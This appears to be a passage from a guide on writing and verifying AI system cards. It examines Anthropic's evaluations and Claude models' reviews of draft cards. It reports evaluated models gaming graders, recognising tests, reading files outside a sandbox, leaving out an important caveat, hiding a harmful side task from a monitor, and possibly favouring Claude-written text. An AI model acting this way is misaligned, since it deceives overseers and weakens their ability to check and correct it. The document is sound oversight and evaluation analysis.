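|---|---|---|
| Premise | Anthropic has already assessed the risk from Mythos Preview | A mistake in that assessment |
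| Premise | Opus 4.8 is no more capable than Mythos Preview at anything dangerous | A dangerous task that Opus 4.8 does better |
| Evidence | Opus 4.8 was generally worse at cyberattacks but better on two chemical and biological tests | Tests that understate what Opus 4.8 can do |
| Unstated premise | A model that is no more capable poses no more risk | Lighter safeguards, wider access or less resistance to attackers |
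| Conclusion | The earlier assessment covers Opus 4.8 | |

If an entry in the last column turns out to be true, safety engineers call it a defeater, meaning a fact that invalidates the inference even if every number in the evidence is right.

The two biological tests may undermine the premise about capability. Opus 4.8 beat Mythos Preview at designing DNA that evades screening and at predicting the behaviour of RNA sequences. Anthropic discounted both results. It later admitted that the automatic grader for the DNA test makes mistakes in both directions, which supports discounting the DNA result but not the RNA one. However, a slightly weaker model will sometimes win by chance in a large set of tests.

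The hijacking results challenge the unstated premise that a model is no more risky if it is no more capable. Opus 4.8 was no better than Mythos Preview at most of the dangerous tasks, but attackers hijacked it in eight scenarios, compared with three for Mythos Preview. A hijacked assistant can seriously harm a customer without making a catastrophe more likely, so these results probably don't overturn the decision about the risk report. But the card can't rely on the premise elsewhere.

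The meaning of a conclusion can also change between cards. Anthropic reworded its threshold for new chemical and biological weapons. The old wording described a model that could help attackers make and deploy such weapons. The new wording requires a model to "functionally substitute for the scarce human expertise" involved. Anthropic calls this a clarification, but the reader who criticised the hijacking section calls it a stricter threshold. If the reader is right, a model could meet the old threshold but not the new one. A drafting model that wrote "like its predecessors, Opus 4.8 does not cross the threshold" would hide the change.

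### When the test does not match the conclusion

Sometimes the evidence is sound but bears on a different question. In *Claude Opus 5*, thezvi disputes Anthropic's reasons for giving Opus 5 lighter biology filters than Fable 5. Anthropic judged Opus 5 weaker because the model spent too long checking its own work and overcomplicated tasks. By thezvi's account, it sat idle for eight hours of a 24-hour study that cost $10,000.

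The missing premise is that a user could not easily get around these faults. thezvi thinks a smart user could, by giving better instructions, intervening when the model stalls or trying again. Anthropic could test this by repeating the study with a person who is allowed to step in. thezvi also thought Opus 5 looked slightly better than Mythos 5 at virology. That order reversed on the Virology Capabilities Test when Anthropic updated the test in September, so this part of the objection is now weaker.

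The alignment section of the Opus 4.8 card has a harder version of the problem. Anthropic rated the alignment risk "very low", partly because the model behaved well in tests. That inference assumes the model behaves the same way when nobody is testing it. This is a question of construct validity, meaning whether a test measures what its name suggests.

Anthropic's own evidence casts some doubt on the assumption. In about 0.1% of training episodes, Opus 4.8 speculated in its written reasoning about how to satisfy a grader in ways that departed from the task's intent. Researchers who examined the model's internal activity found signs of awareness of grading in about 5% of sampled episodes, and of exploiting it in about 0.5%. The 0.5% figure depends on how the researchers worded their prompt and includes cases Anthropic considers harmless. Even so, Anthropic concedes that reading the written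 reasoning may not be enough to monitor this behaviour.

Anthropic's researchers also suppressed the model's internal signals associated with being tested. The model then became moderately more willing to cooperate with misuse, and more prone to deception and important omissions. However, suppressing one meaningless signal reduced the model's remarks about being tested by about as much, so the experiment doesn't isolate the cause. Anthropic says that the model's tendency to think about graders did not lead to more misaligned behaviour, and that it found no coherent dangerous goals. These findings are somewhat reassuring, but they rest on the same kind of test.

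The evidence supports the narrower conclusion that Opus 4.8 behaved well under conditions it could often recognise as tests. When the UK institute asked it to tell tests from real use, it was right 79% of the time, compared with 68% for Opus 4.7. Separately, older Claude models did much of the grading and may have favoured another Claude model.

### Results that outsiders cannot repeat

Readers can challenge an inference using only the card, but to challenge a result they usually need to repeat the test. Simula explains that outsiders cannot repeat several of the tests in the Fable 5 and Mythos 5 card because the tests relied on Anthropic's internal software, private methods, large computing budgets or settings that customers could not select. When Simula published its analysis, outsiders could not run the models at all, because a US export control order had barred foreign nationals from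 using them and Anthropic had shut them down for everyone.

A result that cannot be repeated may still be correct. Epoch AI, a research organisation that tracks AI progress, tested leading models released between 2023 and 2025 on GPQA, a set of graduate-level science questions. Most developers' published scores were close to Epoch's, which suggests that systematic exaggeration is rare on this test. But GPQA is public and easy to run, so a developer who inflated a score would expect somebody to notice, a deterrent that private tests lack.

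Longer tasks also leave more room for honest testers to get different results. On part of RE-Bench, which tests AI research engineering, Claude 3.6 Sonnet scored 0.21 in Anthropic's run and 0.51 in an earlier run by METR. Anthropic noted that the scores were not directly comparable, and Stein-Perlman suspects that the company had done less to bring out the model's abilities. The two testers' scores differed by 0.30, while Anthropic's scores for Claude 3.6 Sonnet and its successor differed by only 0.03. An accurate report of Anthropic's run would have misled a reader who wanted to know what the model can do at its best.

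Developers could label each main result by who can check it: anyone, paying customers, a named outside tester or only the company. Readers would then see whether a verdict of low risk rested mostly on evidence that nobody outside the company had examined. Adding the labels would take little work, because staff already know who has access to the data and the test.

### Can a model find the weak step?

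Most of the research on this question concerns assurance cases. An assurance case is a structured argument that a system has some required property, and a safety case is one that argues the system is safe. Engineers have written assurance cases for decades, for products such as cars and medical devices, and the largest are hundreds of pages long.

In *LLMs as Judges*, Yu, Sivakumar and colleagues (2025) had four language models review four published assurance cases, using four review criteria and three kinds of prompt. They ran each combination five times, which produced 960 reviews. The models rated each case from 1 (perfect) to 5 (totally flawed).

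The four models gave similar average ratings, mostly around 3, but hardly agreed on individual ratings. Their kappa values ranged from −0.16 to 0.15, where 1 means perfect agreement and 0 means no more agreement than chance would produce. Kappa can understate agreement when nearly all the ratings are 2s and 3s, but a developer still could not rely on one model's score to judge a card.

The comments were more useful than the scores. The safety case for a pain-relief pump included an unsupported claim that designers had dealt with the danger of giving too much of the drug. DeepSeek-R1 spotted the problem, explained it and suggested what evidence to add. Gemini 2.0 Flash spotted it too, but also rejected the claim about giving too little, which did have evidence, apparently because the two claims had the same label. All four models sometimes overlooked unsupported claims, the kind of gap a reviewer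 most needs to find.

Detailed instructions made the reviews much better. One of the researchers scored them for informativeness, coherence and usefulness, again with 1 as the best mark. The models' average scores were between 2.9 and 3.6 with a plain prompt, and between 2.0 and 2.6 with step-by-step instructions. Adding a worked example of a review made little further difference. The reviews also contained criticisms of the cases for relying on outside documents that the models didn't have. For a system card, staff could avoid some of these false alarms by supplying the evidence records with the draft.

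These marks are weak evidence. A single person scored all 960 reviews, and Yu and colleagues had no list of known faults to compare the reviews with, so they could not calculate what share of the faults each model found. The models date from 2024 and early 2025, and current ones would probably do better.

A model can also write possible defeaters for people to judge. *Automating Quality Assessment of LLM-Generated Defeaters* (Rohlinger, Ratiu and Wagner, 2026) studied 172 defeaters that GPT-4 had written about a car's cruise control and the protection system for CERN's particle accelerator, the Large Hadron Collider. Two reviewers had rated whether each defeater identified a specific flaw, located it and gave a good reason for it.

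The reviewers often disagreed. On the reasons given for the cruise-control defeaters, their ratings matched in 42 of 75 cases, or 56%. Given how often each used each rating, chance alone would produce about 57%. Kappa compares the observed agreement, *p*ₒ, with the agreement expected by chance, *p*ₑ:

κ = (*p*ₒ − *p*ₑ) / (1 − *p*ₑ) = (0.56 − 0.57) / (1 − 0.57) ≈ −0.02

The best value for any part of the task was 0.44. If experts can't agree on which objections are good, it is hard to train a model to identify the good ones.

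Rohlinger and colleagues trained a small classifier to do so, and report an average F1 score of 0.84 when it is compared with both reviewers together. F1 combines how many of the right items a classifier finds with how many of the items it picks are right, and a perfect score is 1. Compared with each reviewer separately, the classifier scored between 0.43 and 0.69.

The classifier's ratings were also far too high. On the disputed defeaters, it gave the top rating to 92% of the flaws and reasons, while the two reviewers gave it to 55% and 68%. The researchers point out that the classifier agreed with each reviewer more than the reviewers agreed with each other, but this is a low bar because they had picked these defeaters largely because the reviewers disagreed about them. A tool that approves nearly everything would not save a safety team much reading.

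### The objections from NASA

In *Examining Proposed Uses of LLMs to Produce or Assess Assurance Arguments*, NASA engineers Graydon and Lehman (2025) doubt that research on using language models for assurance arguments has shown any benefit. They found 14 works on the subject, only eight of which described a study of whether the method works. Some only tested a model's knowledge of the notation, which it could have learned from online manuals. Six tested whether a model could reproduce argument fragments or defeaters that people had written. The examples were much smaller than a real safety case and came from papers older than the models, so the models may have seen the answers in training.

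Some of their objections would apply even to a much better model. Supervising a model is a different task from writing an argument, and nobody knows how well people supervise. The hard part is thinking about what could go wrong, and a tool that saves typing may tempt people to do less of that thinking. Bloomfield (2025) suggests in *People struggle to produce good assurance cases… would AI do any better?* that people may produce good cases because they struggle with them.

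The later studies do not answer these objections. Yu and colleagues judged the reviews, and Rohlinger and colleagues judged the objections, but neither tested whether a team with a model reaches better decisions about safety than a team without one. Graydon and Lehman add that a model should have to beat other kinds of help as well as unaided people. One cheap alternative is a checklist of common defeaters. For system cards, it could begin with the faults described above:

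> Did the developer test the version it released? Could a determined user work around the weakness? Has the threshold changed since the last card? Could the model detect that it was being tested? Does the conclusion cover only what the test measured?

A developer could compare the options by planting omissions and broken inferences in copies of an old card and giving them to reviewers working without help, with the checklist or with a model. It would then count the faults each group found, the false alarms they raised and the hours they spent. Until someone runs this comparison, it makes sense for staff to write their own objections before they see the model's, so that the model adds to their thinking.

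### More downloads, better decisions?

A complete and well-argued card is no use if readers can't act on it. The largest study of model documentation, *What's documented in AI?* (Liang, Rajani and colleagues, 2024), offers only indirect evidence of how useful cards are to readers. It examined 32,111 model cards on Hugging Face, using data from October 2022. Fewer than half of the site's models had a card, but the models with cards accounted for 90.5% of downloads.

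Most of the cards lacked sections on limitations and evaluation, which a cautious reader would look for first. A keyword search found a training section in 74.3% of the cards, a limitations section in 17.4% and an evaluation section in 15.4%. The last two were more common among the 100 most downloaded models, where 39% had a limitations section and 47% had an evaluation section. Even when a section is present, it may say very little.

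Only 2% of the cards had a section on environmental impact, and model-building tools had automatically written about 85% of those sections. Automation can therefore fill in a topic that people usually skip, at least when a program has already recorded the relevant number. Limitations are harder to fill in this way because no program records them automatically.

Liang and colleagues then ran an experiment on 42 popular models that had no card or one of at most 100 words. A Hugging Face employee, who was also one of the researchers, wrote new cards for them. The cards averaged about 600 words and took about 40 minutes each. The researchers compared weekly downloads in the three weeks before and after, and did the same for 92 similar models whose cards they left alone. The effect is the difference between the two changes:

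effect = (change with a new card) − (change without one)

As an invented example, if downloads rose by 30% for the models with new cards and by 10% for the others, the estimated effect would be 20 percentage points. Subtracting the second change removes trends that affect the whole site. Liang and colleagues describe the actual increase as moderate.

Downloads are the wrong way to judge a safety document. A good card should sometimes persuade a reader not to use a model, and a card that hid the model's limitations might attract more downloads than one that disclosed them. The study shows that documentation can influence what people do, so it is worth testing whether it leads them to better decisions.

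### A test with real readers

One proposal is to test a card's usefulness directly by giving people the card and asking them to make decisions with it. Staff who know the evidence would write the questions and correct answers before anyone drafts the card. The questions below are examples for Anthropic's September card for Fable 5.1 and Mythos 5.1.

| Reader's question | Correct answer |
|---|---|
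| Can I turn off thinking in Opus 5 to save money when it operates a computer? | Only if I accept more risk: with injection probes off, attacks succeeded in 3.57% of attempts without thinking and 0.18% with it |
| Is Fable 5.1 itself easier to attack than Sonnet 5 in coding tasks? | The scores can't settle it, because Opus 4.8 gave 95% of the valid responses |
| Can my team verify that Mythos 5.1 rarely works around safeguards? | Not without Anthropic's logs |
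| Can a regulator rely on Anthropic's own alignment tests alone? | No, an outside partner caught an incident that they missed |

For two of the questions, the correct answer is that the reader can't tell from the card. These questions matter because a confident tone can make readers think the card contains an answer when it doesn't. Readers should also say how sure they are, since those who are wrong are in more danger if they are certain.

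To compare two versions of a card, researchers would randomly assign each reader to one version and set a time limit, perhaps 30 minutes. Suppose the old version leads to 60% correct answers and the researchers want to be able to detect a rise to 75%. For an 80% chance of detecting it at the usual 5% significance level, the number of independent answers they need for each version is:

*n* = (1.96 + 0.84)² × (0.60 × 0.40 + 0.75 × 0.25) / (0.75 − 0.60)² ≈ 149

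When each reader answers ten questions, that reader's answers are correlated, because some people are better at reading these documents. If the correlation is 0.2, the researchers need 1 + 9 × 0.2 = 2.8 times as many answers as they would if the answers were independent, or about 420 answers from 42 readers for each version. A developer could recruit that many customers, policy staff and safety researchers in a few weeks, though it would need more readers to compare the groups.

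If a developer reuses the same questions, its writers will start tailoring cards to those questions. New questions for each card would reduce this, especially if someone outside the drafting team wrote them. Some decisions have no agreed answer. If biologists disagree about a result, for example, the question should test whether readers noticed the disagreement.

Language models could take the test first, which would require little time or money. If a capable model can't answer a question using only the card, the information is probably missing or unclear. But a model's success would not show that a busy person could find the same answer in half an hour, because the model can read all 250 pages, including the appendix.

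## Having a model review the draft

Anthropic has one Claude model review part of the system card for another before publication. The reviewer compares the draft with the company's internal discussions, and Anthropic prints the reviewer's verdict in the card. At least four cards from April to September 2026 contain such a review. All four verdicts were favourable but included criticisms.

### Four reviews since April

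The earliest known example of a model reviewing a draft system card is in the card for Claude Opus 4.7, released on 16 April 2026. Anthropic published the Mythos Preview card nine days earlier, and its table of contents lists no such review. An older card could contain one under another heading.

The blog post *Mythos Co-evaluated Opus 4.7* (2026) quotes much of the April exchange. Anthropic gave Mythos Preview a near-final draft of the alignment section and access to relevant internal Slack discussions. Mythos Preview called the section a fair summary, but found some of the opening bullet points milder than the detailed findings or the researchers' own language. It also warned that staff had worked under time pressure, that they could not fully explain the results on evaluation awareness (a model's recognition that it is being tested), and that they had less evidence from internal use than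 for some earlier models. Anthropic broadly agreed, according to allthings.how.

In May, Anthropic had Mythos Preview review the Opus 4.8 card. The model found its own review of Opus 4.7 in the company's records and wrote a very similar one. Anthropic then told it to avoid discussions of earlier reviews and listed places where it might find them.

| Card | Reviewer | Main criticisms | Anthropic's response |
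|---|---|---|---|
| Opus 4.7, April | Mythos Preview | Some summary points too mild; time pressure; unexplained results; thin evidence from internal use | Broad agreement |
| Opus 4.8, May | Mythos Preview | No test aimed at training-gaming; early stopping not linked to evidence from the model's internals; one claim to confirm on the released version | Broad agreement; better measurements of training-gaming would be ideal |
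| Opus 5, July | Mythos 5 | Nothing on how the model manages other AI agents; measurements of retracted claims understated; some inconsistencies | Broad agreement; plans for new tests |
| Fable 5.1, September | Mythos 5 | Three omissions | Broad agreement; a reason for each omission |

Training-gaming means behaving well in training to earn reward, whatever the model would do otherwise. The criticisms about training-gaming and managing agents were the most useful because they identified gaps in the testing as well as in the text.

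### The September review

For the Fable 5.1 card, Anthropic gave Mythos 5 access to many internal Slack channels, which held the vast majority of the discussion of the alignment assessment. Mythos 5 could also delegate tasks to subagents, which are extra model instances. Anthropic asked it to compare the draft with the internal discussions and look for material misrepresentations, missing concerns and other important shortfalls. Anthropic also told it to focus on high-level points and ignore typos and minor mistakes.

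Anthropic also asked for a short opinion it could publish. The opinion had to leave out competitively sensitive information, details that would draw attention to ways of misusing the model, and claims the company was not fairly confident it could stand behind. Anthropic said it wanted to be as transparent as possible within those limits.

Mythos 5 called the draft accurate and "unusually candid". It found that Anthropic had reported setbacks as plainly as improvements, and that the figures it spot-checked matched the underlying data. Its three reservations were about what Anthropic had left out.

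The first concerned the incident in which an outside partner caught Fable 5.1 reading files outside its sandbox. Staff had grouped this internally with two other observations of resourceful but concerning behaviour, which the card covered only in aggregate. Anthropic replied that it needed outside partners' approval to describe the other two, and that it considered neither as concerning as the sandbox incident. The explanation is reasonable, but without the review, readers would not have known that staff saw the three cases as related.

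Mythos 5 also flagged that the draft omitted a borderline result on sensitive content. The result came from the automated behavioural audit, in which one model probes another in simulated scenarios. Anthropic said it had left the result out because it was within the noise. That answer is weaker, because the card reports other differences within the noise, including a factual accuracy score slightly below that of Mythos 5. According to the review, changes to Anthropic's products had also since addressed the issue, which suggests that someone thought it worth fixing. A developer can fairly omit noisy results if it applies the same rule to good and bad ones.

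The third reservation was that Anthropic's list of blind spots in the audit omitted some known gaps, such as thin coverage of certain rare but serious behaviours. Anthropic answered that some behaviours are too rare for any feasible number of tests to characterise, which makes this an inherent limitation rather than a temporary blind spot. The arithmetic supports this. One version of the audit had about 720 investigations per model. If a behaviour never appeared in them, its true rate could still be as high as 3 ÷ 720, or about 0.4%, even if every investigation gave it an equal chance to appear. But readers need to know about this limitation even if nobody can fix it, so Anthropic should have included it in the list.

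Mythos 5 was also connected to the sandbox incident. When the partner searched its older results, it found that Fable 5, the public configuration of Mythos 5, had used the same exploit. The reviewer was therefore assessing an account of something that the same underlying model had done. Mythos 5 still raised the incident first and pointed to related behaviour. This is mildly reassuring, though one example cannot show that a reviewer is impartial.

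### Did the text change?

Anthropic does not publish the drafts its reviewers read, so outsiders can only look for signs of a change in the finished card. In the executive summary for Opus 4.7, Anthropic said that suppressing the model's sense of being tested had a "modest" effect on deception, but in the detailed section it called the results "moderately concerning" because some of the model's apparent honesty might depend on conditions that resemble a test. *Mythos Co-evaluated Opus 4.7* quotes both passages. The reviewer had complained about the same kind of softening in the alignment section's bullet points, not in the executive summary.

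Mythos Preview's May review included a request for Anthropic to acknowledge that no test specifically looked for training-gaming. The published list of key findings still includes the claim that the model's speculation about graders did not lead to more unwanted behaviour, without that caveat. The caveat first appears two pages later, in the review. The review also included a suggestion to link early stopping to evidence from the model's internals, but the section on pilot use mentions early stopping without making that link.

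The July card contains the sentence "We made revisions in response to this review." Mythos 5 wrote it in Anthropic's voice, as part of the text it suggested for publication. Anthropic mentions only future plans in its own reply underneath. Mythos 5 may have written the sentence after seeing a revised draft, or before anyone had changed anything. The claim needs an evidence record, like every other claim in the card.

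In July, Mythos 5 recommended that Anthropic acknowledge its audit's limited coverage of settings with several agents. Anthropic did so in the September card, describing this coverage as "relatively thin" in the introduction to the alignment section. Anthropic had also promised in July to add new measures of overconfidence. The September card lacks the July card's section on overconfidence, although the audit may measure it under another name.

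Developers could make this easier to follow by numbering each objection and recording whether they changed the text, ran a new test or rejected the objection. They should also publish the old and new wording when it contains nothing sensitive. Otherwise, the same criticism could appear in reviews for years while developers presented it in each card as evidence of candour.

### What a favourable verdict is worth

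The meaning of a model's verdict depends on the question it was given. thezvi points out in *Opus 4.7 Part 1* that Anthropic asked whether the text was a broadly accurate summary of its internal investigations, not whether the investigations had reached the right conclusion. If every researcher had misunderstood a test, a draft that repeated the misunderstanding would pass.

Drake Thomas of Anthropic defends the method in a comment that thezvi quotes. Outsiders cannot read the company's Slack messages, but they may trust it not to lie outright about what a model said after reading them. It is harder for them to trust the company's own judgement on a messy question where it has an incentive to favour one answer. The argument works best when outsiders know the model's character well and the developer reports exactly what it asked, and Anthropic did publish its main prompt.

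However, the developer still chooses the reviewer, the records and the number of attempts. The May card shows that Anthropic had the model write at least one review that it did not publish, the one that resembled the Opus 4.7 review. It had a good reason to reject that version and disclosed it, but readers also need to know how many other attempts there were. Suppose a reviewer raises a particular serious concern in 60% of runs. If a developer ran it five times, the chance that at least one review would omit the concern is:

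1 − 0.6⁵ ≈ 92%

A developer could almost always avoid the concern, without editing any review, by publishing only the most favorable one. Publishing every run would prevent this, as would committing to publish the first run that followed the stated procedure.

The value of a favourable verdict also depends on how often the reviewer would give one to a misleading draft. Buck Shlegeris of Redwood Research, an AI safety organisation, asked Anthropic to find out by making the summary unreasonable to various degrees. Suppose a reader thinks there is an 80% chance that a draft is fair, and the reviewer approves 95% of fair drafts. If it also approves 60% of misleading ones, its approval raises the reader's confidence only a little:

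(0.80 × 0.95) ÷ (0.80 × 0.95 + 0.20 × 0.60) ≈ 86%

If the reviewer approved only 10% of misleading drafts, its approval would raise the figure to about 97%. Anthropic has not published the approval rate for misleading drafts, so outsiders cannot tell which case is closer to the truth.

These reviews also cover only the alignment section. In September, they left out the biological weapons judgements and the prompt injection results, where Gray Swan had found the mislabelled thinking settings. Even within the alignment section, the reviewer is told to ignore minor mistakes, so a claim checker still has to look for them. For example, Anthropic describes "isolated cases" of Fable 5.1 reading files outside the sandbox in the introduction, but the full account describes one trial in thousands, so a reader cannot tell whether it happened once or several times.

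### Does Claude go easy on Claude?

Anthropic measures one form of self-preference by having a model grade transcripts of bad behaviour, such as misleading output or unauthorised actions. It tells the grader either that Claude wrote the transcript or that another developer's model did. The transcripts are the same under both labels, so any difference in the average score comes from the label. In September, Anthropic reported that Mythos 5.1 was 0.1 points out of 10 more lenient towards transcripts labelled as Claude's. Mythos 5.1 was the first model since Opus 4.7 to show a clear bias.

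This figure is for Mythos 5.1, but the September reviewer was Mythos 5. *Section 4b*, a set of public notes on the Mythos Preview card, reports biases below 0.2 points for Mythos Preview and Opus 4.6. Claude Haiku 4.5 showed measurable favouritism, and Claude Sonnet 4.6 was in between. The notes treat a bias below 0.2 as marginal, while Anthropic calls one of 0.1 clear. These descriptions are compatible, because even a small bias can be clear if there are enough transcripts to distinguish it from zero.

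A bias of 0.1 points would rarely change a grade. Its effect on a written review is harder to estimate, because the reviewer decides which problems to mention and how strongly to state them instead of giving a score. Slight leniency could matter most for a borderline concern, like the audit result that Anthropic omitted.

Changing the label also cannot detect favouritism that comes from the writing itself. thezvi argues that Claude models can now recognise Claude's writing whatever the label says. If so, the grader may favour the transcript in both conditions, and the measured difference will be too small. He proposes giving Claude real transcripts from both Claude and other models, then comparing its scores with those of a different judge:

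self-preference = (Claude's score for Claude − Claude's score for others) − (outside judge's score for Claude − outside judge's score for others)

In an invented example, a Claude judge gives Claude's transcripts 7.4 on average and other models' transcripts 6.9. A judge from another developer gives them 7.1 and 6.9, so Claude's transcripts may be 0.2 points better. The Claude judge scores them 0.5 points higher, and the remaining 0.3 is its self-preference. The other models' transcripts should come from a third developer, since the outside judge might favour its own family too.

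Independent studies support thezvi's concern. In *LLM Evaluators Recognize and Favor Their Own Generations*, Panickssery, Bowman and Feng (2024) had models compare summaries of news articles. GPT-4 and Llama 2 identified their own summaries more often than chance. When the researchers trained models to do this better, the models' preference for their own summaries grew in proportion.

*Self-Preference Bias in LLM-as-a-Judge* (Wataoka, Takahashi and Ri, 2024) suggests another cause. Models gave higher scores than people did to text with low perplexity, meaning text the model can easily predict, even when the model had not written it. A Claude reviewer might therefore prefer a passage that Claude drafted because the wording is easy for it to predict, and removing the author's name would not help. Both studies used older models and measured judgements of quality, not the detection of omissions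 in a safety document, so the size of the effect on a system card is unknown.

### Bias, blind spots and distortion

Self-preference is only one reason a model might fail to report a problem, and curing it would leave two others.

| Problem | What happens in the review | How staff could test for it | Remedy |
|---|---|---|---|
| Bias | The reviewer sees the problem but treats it too kindly | Compare its judgements with an outside judge's | Remove signs of authorship; use another model family |
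| Shared blind spot | The reviewer misses what the authors or graders also missed | Use errors that people or outside testers discovered | Add a different kind of reviewer or evidence |
| Deliberate distortion | The reviewer sees the problem and hides it | Compare what it read and reasoned with what it reported | Limit its role and have people investigate |

Shared blind spots are a particular concern because Claude models produce much of the evidence that a Claude reviewer reads. In September, Anthropic used Opus 4.8 to measure how often Mythos 5.1 reasoned about graders, and used a Claude-based investigator to interpret Mythos 5.1's internal activity. *Construct validity of Claude Opus 4.8's system card* warns that agreement between evaluators from one family may reflect shared assumptions.

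Anthropic ran the May audit with two investigator models, Mythos Preview and a version of Opus 4.7 trained without the usual refusals. Their results generally agreed, and switching between them never reversed a significant result, which is good evidence that the results did not depend on one investigator's quirks. But both were Claude models, so comparing them could not reveal a weakness they shared. Outside evaluators can reveal such weaknesses, and they later caught incidents that Anthropic's own tests had missed.

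A model reviewer could deliberately distort its report. There is no evidence that any of the published reviewers did, but Anthropic found related behaviour in an early version of Mythos 5.1. Researchers used a tool that translates a model's internal activity into words, mostly on transcripts that monitors had already flagged. In some transcripts, the model seemed to consider a caveat important but left it out of its answer. If a reviewer did the same, readers would find it hard to tell from its published opinion.

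In a separate test, Anthropic told Mythos 5.1 to complete a harmful side task without alerting a monitor. It succeeded in 16–17% of attempts when the monitor could see its reasoning. This shows that the model can sometimes hide its actions when told to, not that it tends to do so unprompted.

Logs of the reviewer's work would help staff tell these problems apart. If the reviewer never opened the Slack thread about an incident, its search was incomplete. If it opened the thread, noted that the incident was serious and then left it out, the omission needs a closer look. The cause might be bias, distortion or a concern about confidentiality.

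### Fourteen errors out of twenty

Staff can test how well a reviewer finds known problems by planting errors in a draft, as they would to test a claim checker. They should plant the errors in copies of a card that specialists have already checked, and give the reviewer those copies under the same conditions as a real draft. No developer is known to have published such a test for a system card reviewer.

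For the Fable 5.1 card, staff could delete the sandbox incident, remove the word "weak" from a claim based on weak evidence, or report the slight regression from Opus 5 as an improvement. Each copy should contain only one or two changes, because a draft with 20 obvious faults would look like a test.

Records the reviewer can access may also reveal the planted errors. If staff discuss the errors on Slack, the reviewer may find the answers there. If it can open the original draft, it can find every change by comparing the two versions, which wouldn't test its judgement.

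Suppose the reviewer finds 14 of 20 planted errors, a detection rate of 70%. The Wilson interval, a standard formula for the uncertainty in a percentage, gives the range of true rates that are plausible at 95% confidence:

(*p* + *z*²/2*n* ± *z*√(*p*(1 − *p*)/*n* + *z*²/4*n*²)) / (1 + *z*²/*n*)

With *p* = 0.70, *n* = 20 and *z* = 1.96, the interval runs from about 48% to 85%, so the reviewer might miss anywhere from about half of such errors to about one in seven. If it found 70 of 100, the interval would narrow to about 60% to 78%.

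The overall rate can also hide a weakness at finding one type of error. Suppose the 20 errors were five each of wrong figures, softened statements, unsupported conclusions and omissions, and the reviewer found five, four, three and two respectively. It would seem worst at omissions, but two out of five is consistent with a true rate anywhere from 12% to 77%. Staff who care most about omissions should plant more of them.

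A reviewer could get a perfect detection rate by objecting to every passage, so the test also needs unaltered passages. If the reviewer objects to six of 40 unaltered passages, the false alarm rate is 15%, with a 95% confidence interval of about 7% to 29%. Specialists should check those six objections before counting them as false alarms, because the reviewer may have found a real error.

As with a claim checker, most of the objections would be false alarms. If five of a draft's 200 passages were seriously flawed, the reviewer would on average find three or four of them and object to about 29 sound ones. That many false alarms may be acceptable for a document about catastrophic risk, especially if each objection takes only a few minutes to check.

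A planted-error test works less well against deliberate distortion. A model that recognised the test could report every planted error and still conceal a real one. Staff can make the planted errors look more natural by copying mistakes from real drafts, but they would still need the logs and an independent investigation.

### Choosing other reviewers

A model from another developer should be less prone to favour Claude, but its mistakes may not be independent of Claude's. *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models* (Kim, Garg and colleagues, 2025) compared more than 350 models. On one set of questions, when two models were both wrong, they gave the same wrong answer 60% of the time. Larger and more accurate models had highly correlated errors even when they came from different companies.

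Confidentiality probably rules out sending the draft to a competitor's online service, but Anthropic could run another developer's open-weight model on its own computers. That model might be weaker than Claude, but a test with planted errors could show whether it catches enough errors that Claude misses to make up for this.

Adding reviewers helps only to the extent that they miss different errors. Suppose a draft contains 20 errors and each of two reviewers misses 30% of them. If their misses are independent, about two errors will get past both reviewers. If they share all their blind spots, six will. Running the same model twice may catch errors it overlooked by chance, but probably not those it consistently misunderstands. *Replacing Judges with Juries* (Verga, Hofstätter and colleagues, 2024) found that a panel of smaller models from different families judged answers better than one large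 model, with less bias toward the judges' own outputs. The study did not test reviews of safety documents.

Two reviewers can also give staff a rough idea of how many problems remain in a real draft. Suppose one finds 12 genuine problems and the other finds ten, with eight in common. If they work independently, the estimated total is:

12 × 10 ÷ 8 = 15

Together the reviewers have found 14 problems, so about one remains. Ecologists use the same method to estimate animal populations. If the reviewers share blind spots, their lists overlap more than independent lists would, and the method underestimates how many problems remain.

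Human specialists have knowledge that may never have reached Slack, such as a biologist's experience of why a laboratory method fails. But they are not always better at finding errors. OpenAI's *LLM Critics Help Catch LLM Bugs* (McAleese, Pokorny et al., 2024) compared trained models with human contractors at reviewing code, including code with planted bugs. The models caught more bugs but also reported some that did not exist. People working with a model caught about as many bugs as the model alone, with fewer false reports.

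The contractors were not specialists in the safety of frontier models, and a bug in code is easier to confirm than a misleading emphasis. A developer should therefore include specialists in its planted-error test. The models may be better at finding a concern buried in thousands of messages, while the specialists may be better at noticing that the whole discussion depends on a bad test.

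## Approving, publishing and correcting the document

Models can draft and criticise a system card, but they cannot answer for it. If a sentence turns out to be false, a person has to explain how it got there and correct it. In November 2026, Anthropic withheld much of the evidence behind an outside report on its research. ETV Bharat's *Anthropic Is Rapidly Accelerating AI Development Amid Slowdown Calls* (2026) quotes the public reply of co-founder Sam McCandlish. He accepted that the redactions made the report harder to check, but gave reasons for them and called them the right decision, so readers who disagree know whose decision it was.

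The developer stays responsible for its card under laws such as SB 53, even if software wrote the text. Inside the company, each section also needs a named person who has checked it.

### A signature that can be wrong

In a useful sign-off, a named person states which claims they checked against which records, for example "I compared the 38 claims in the virology section with records VIR-01 to VIR-12 on 3 August." That statement would be false if the signer had skipped half the claims, so they have a reason to do the work. "Approved by the safety team" gives readers almost no information, because no evidence could show it to be false. A specific statement matters more when a model wrote the draft, because the signer hasn't already looked up the facts while writing it.

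The closest precedent is a checklist that METR used in 2025 when it reviewed Anthropic's pilot report on sabotage risk. Its ten assumptions, reproduced in METR's *Review of the Anthropic Summer 2025 Pilot Sabotage Risk Report* (2025), included that nobody had trained the model in a way that would silently reduce a dangerous ability, and that the model's written reasoning was not misleadingly innocent. Anthropic had to say whether it could confirm each assumption and briefly explain why. METR also asked Anthropic to let its employees read the answers, so that anyone who knew an answer was wrong could object.

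At least one answer proved unreliable. Anthropic first indicated that training had put negligible pressure on the model's written reasoning. Such pressure matters because a model penalised for revealing bad intentions may learn to leave them out, and people who monitor the reasoning will then see nothing wrong. When METR asked for details, Anthropic investigated further, found that the pressure may not have been negligible and revised parts of its report. The first answer could have been sincere, but the investigation might have happened sooner if the form had included a question about which records the person had examined.

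METR wanted to test the answers by interviewing employees who had not seen them. It had done only one interview by the time it published, and noticed no substantial inconsistencies. One interview is very little evidence, and the process would not have stopped a developer from deliberately deceiving its reviewer.

Different people should sign for different claims. An engineer can confirm that a score matches its record, but a biologist has to answer for what the score means. Whoever signs for a risk verdict should also have the power to delay the release, because otherwise the signature may show only that they were told about the verdict.

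### What METR accepted and disputed in 2025

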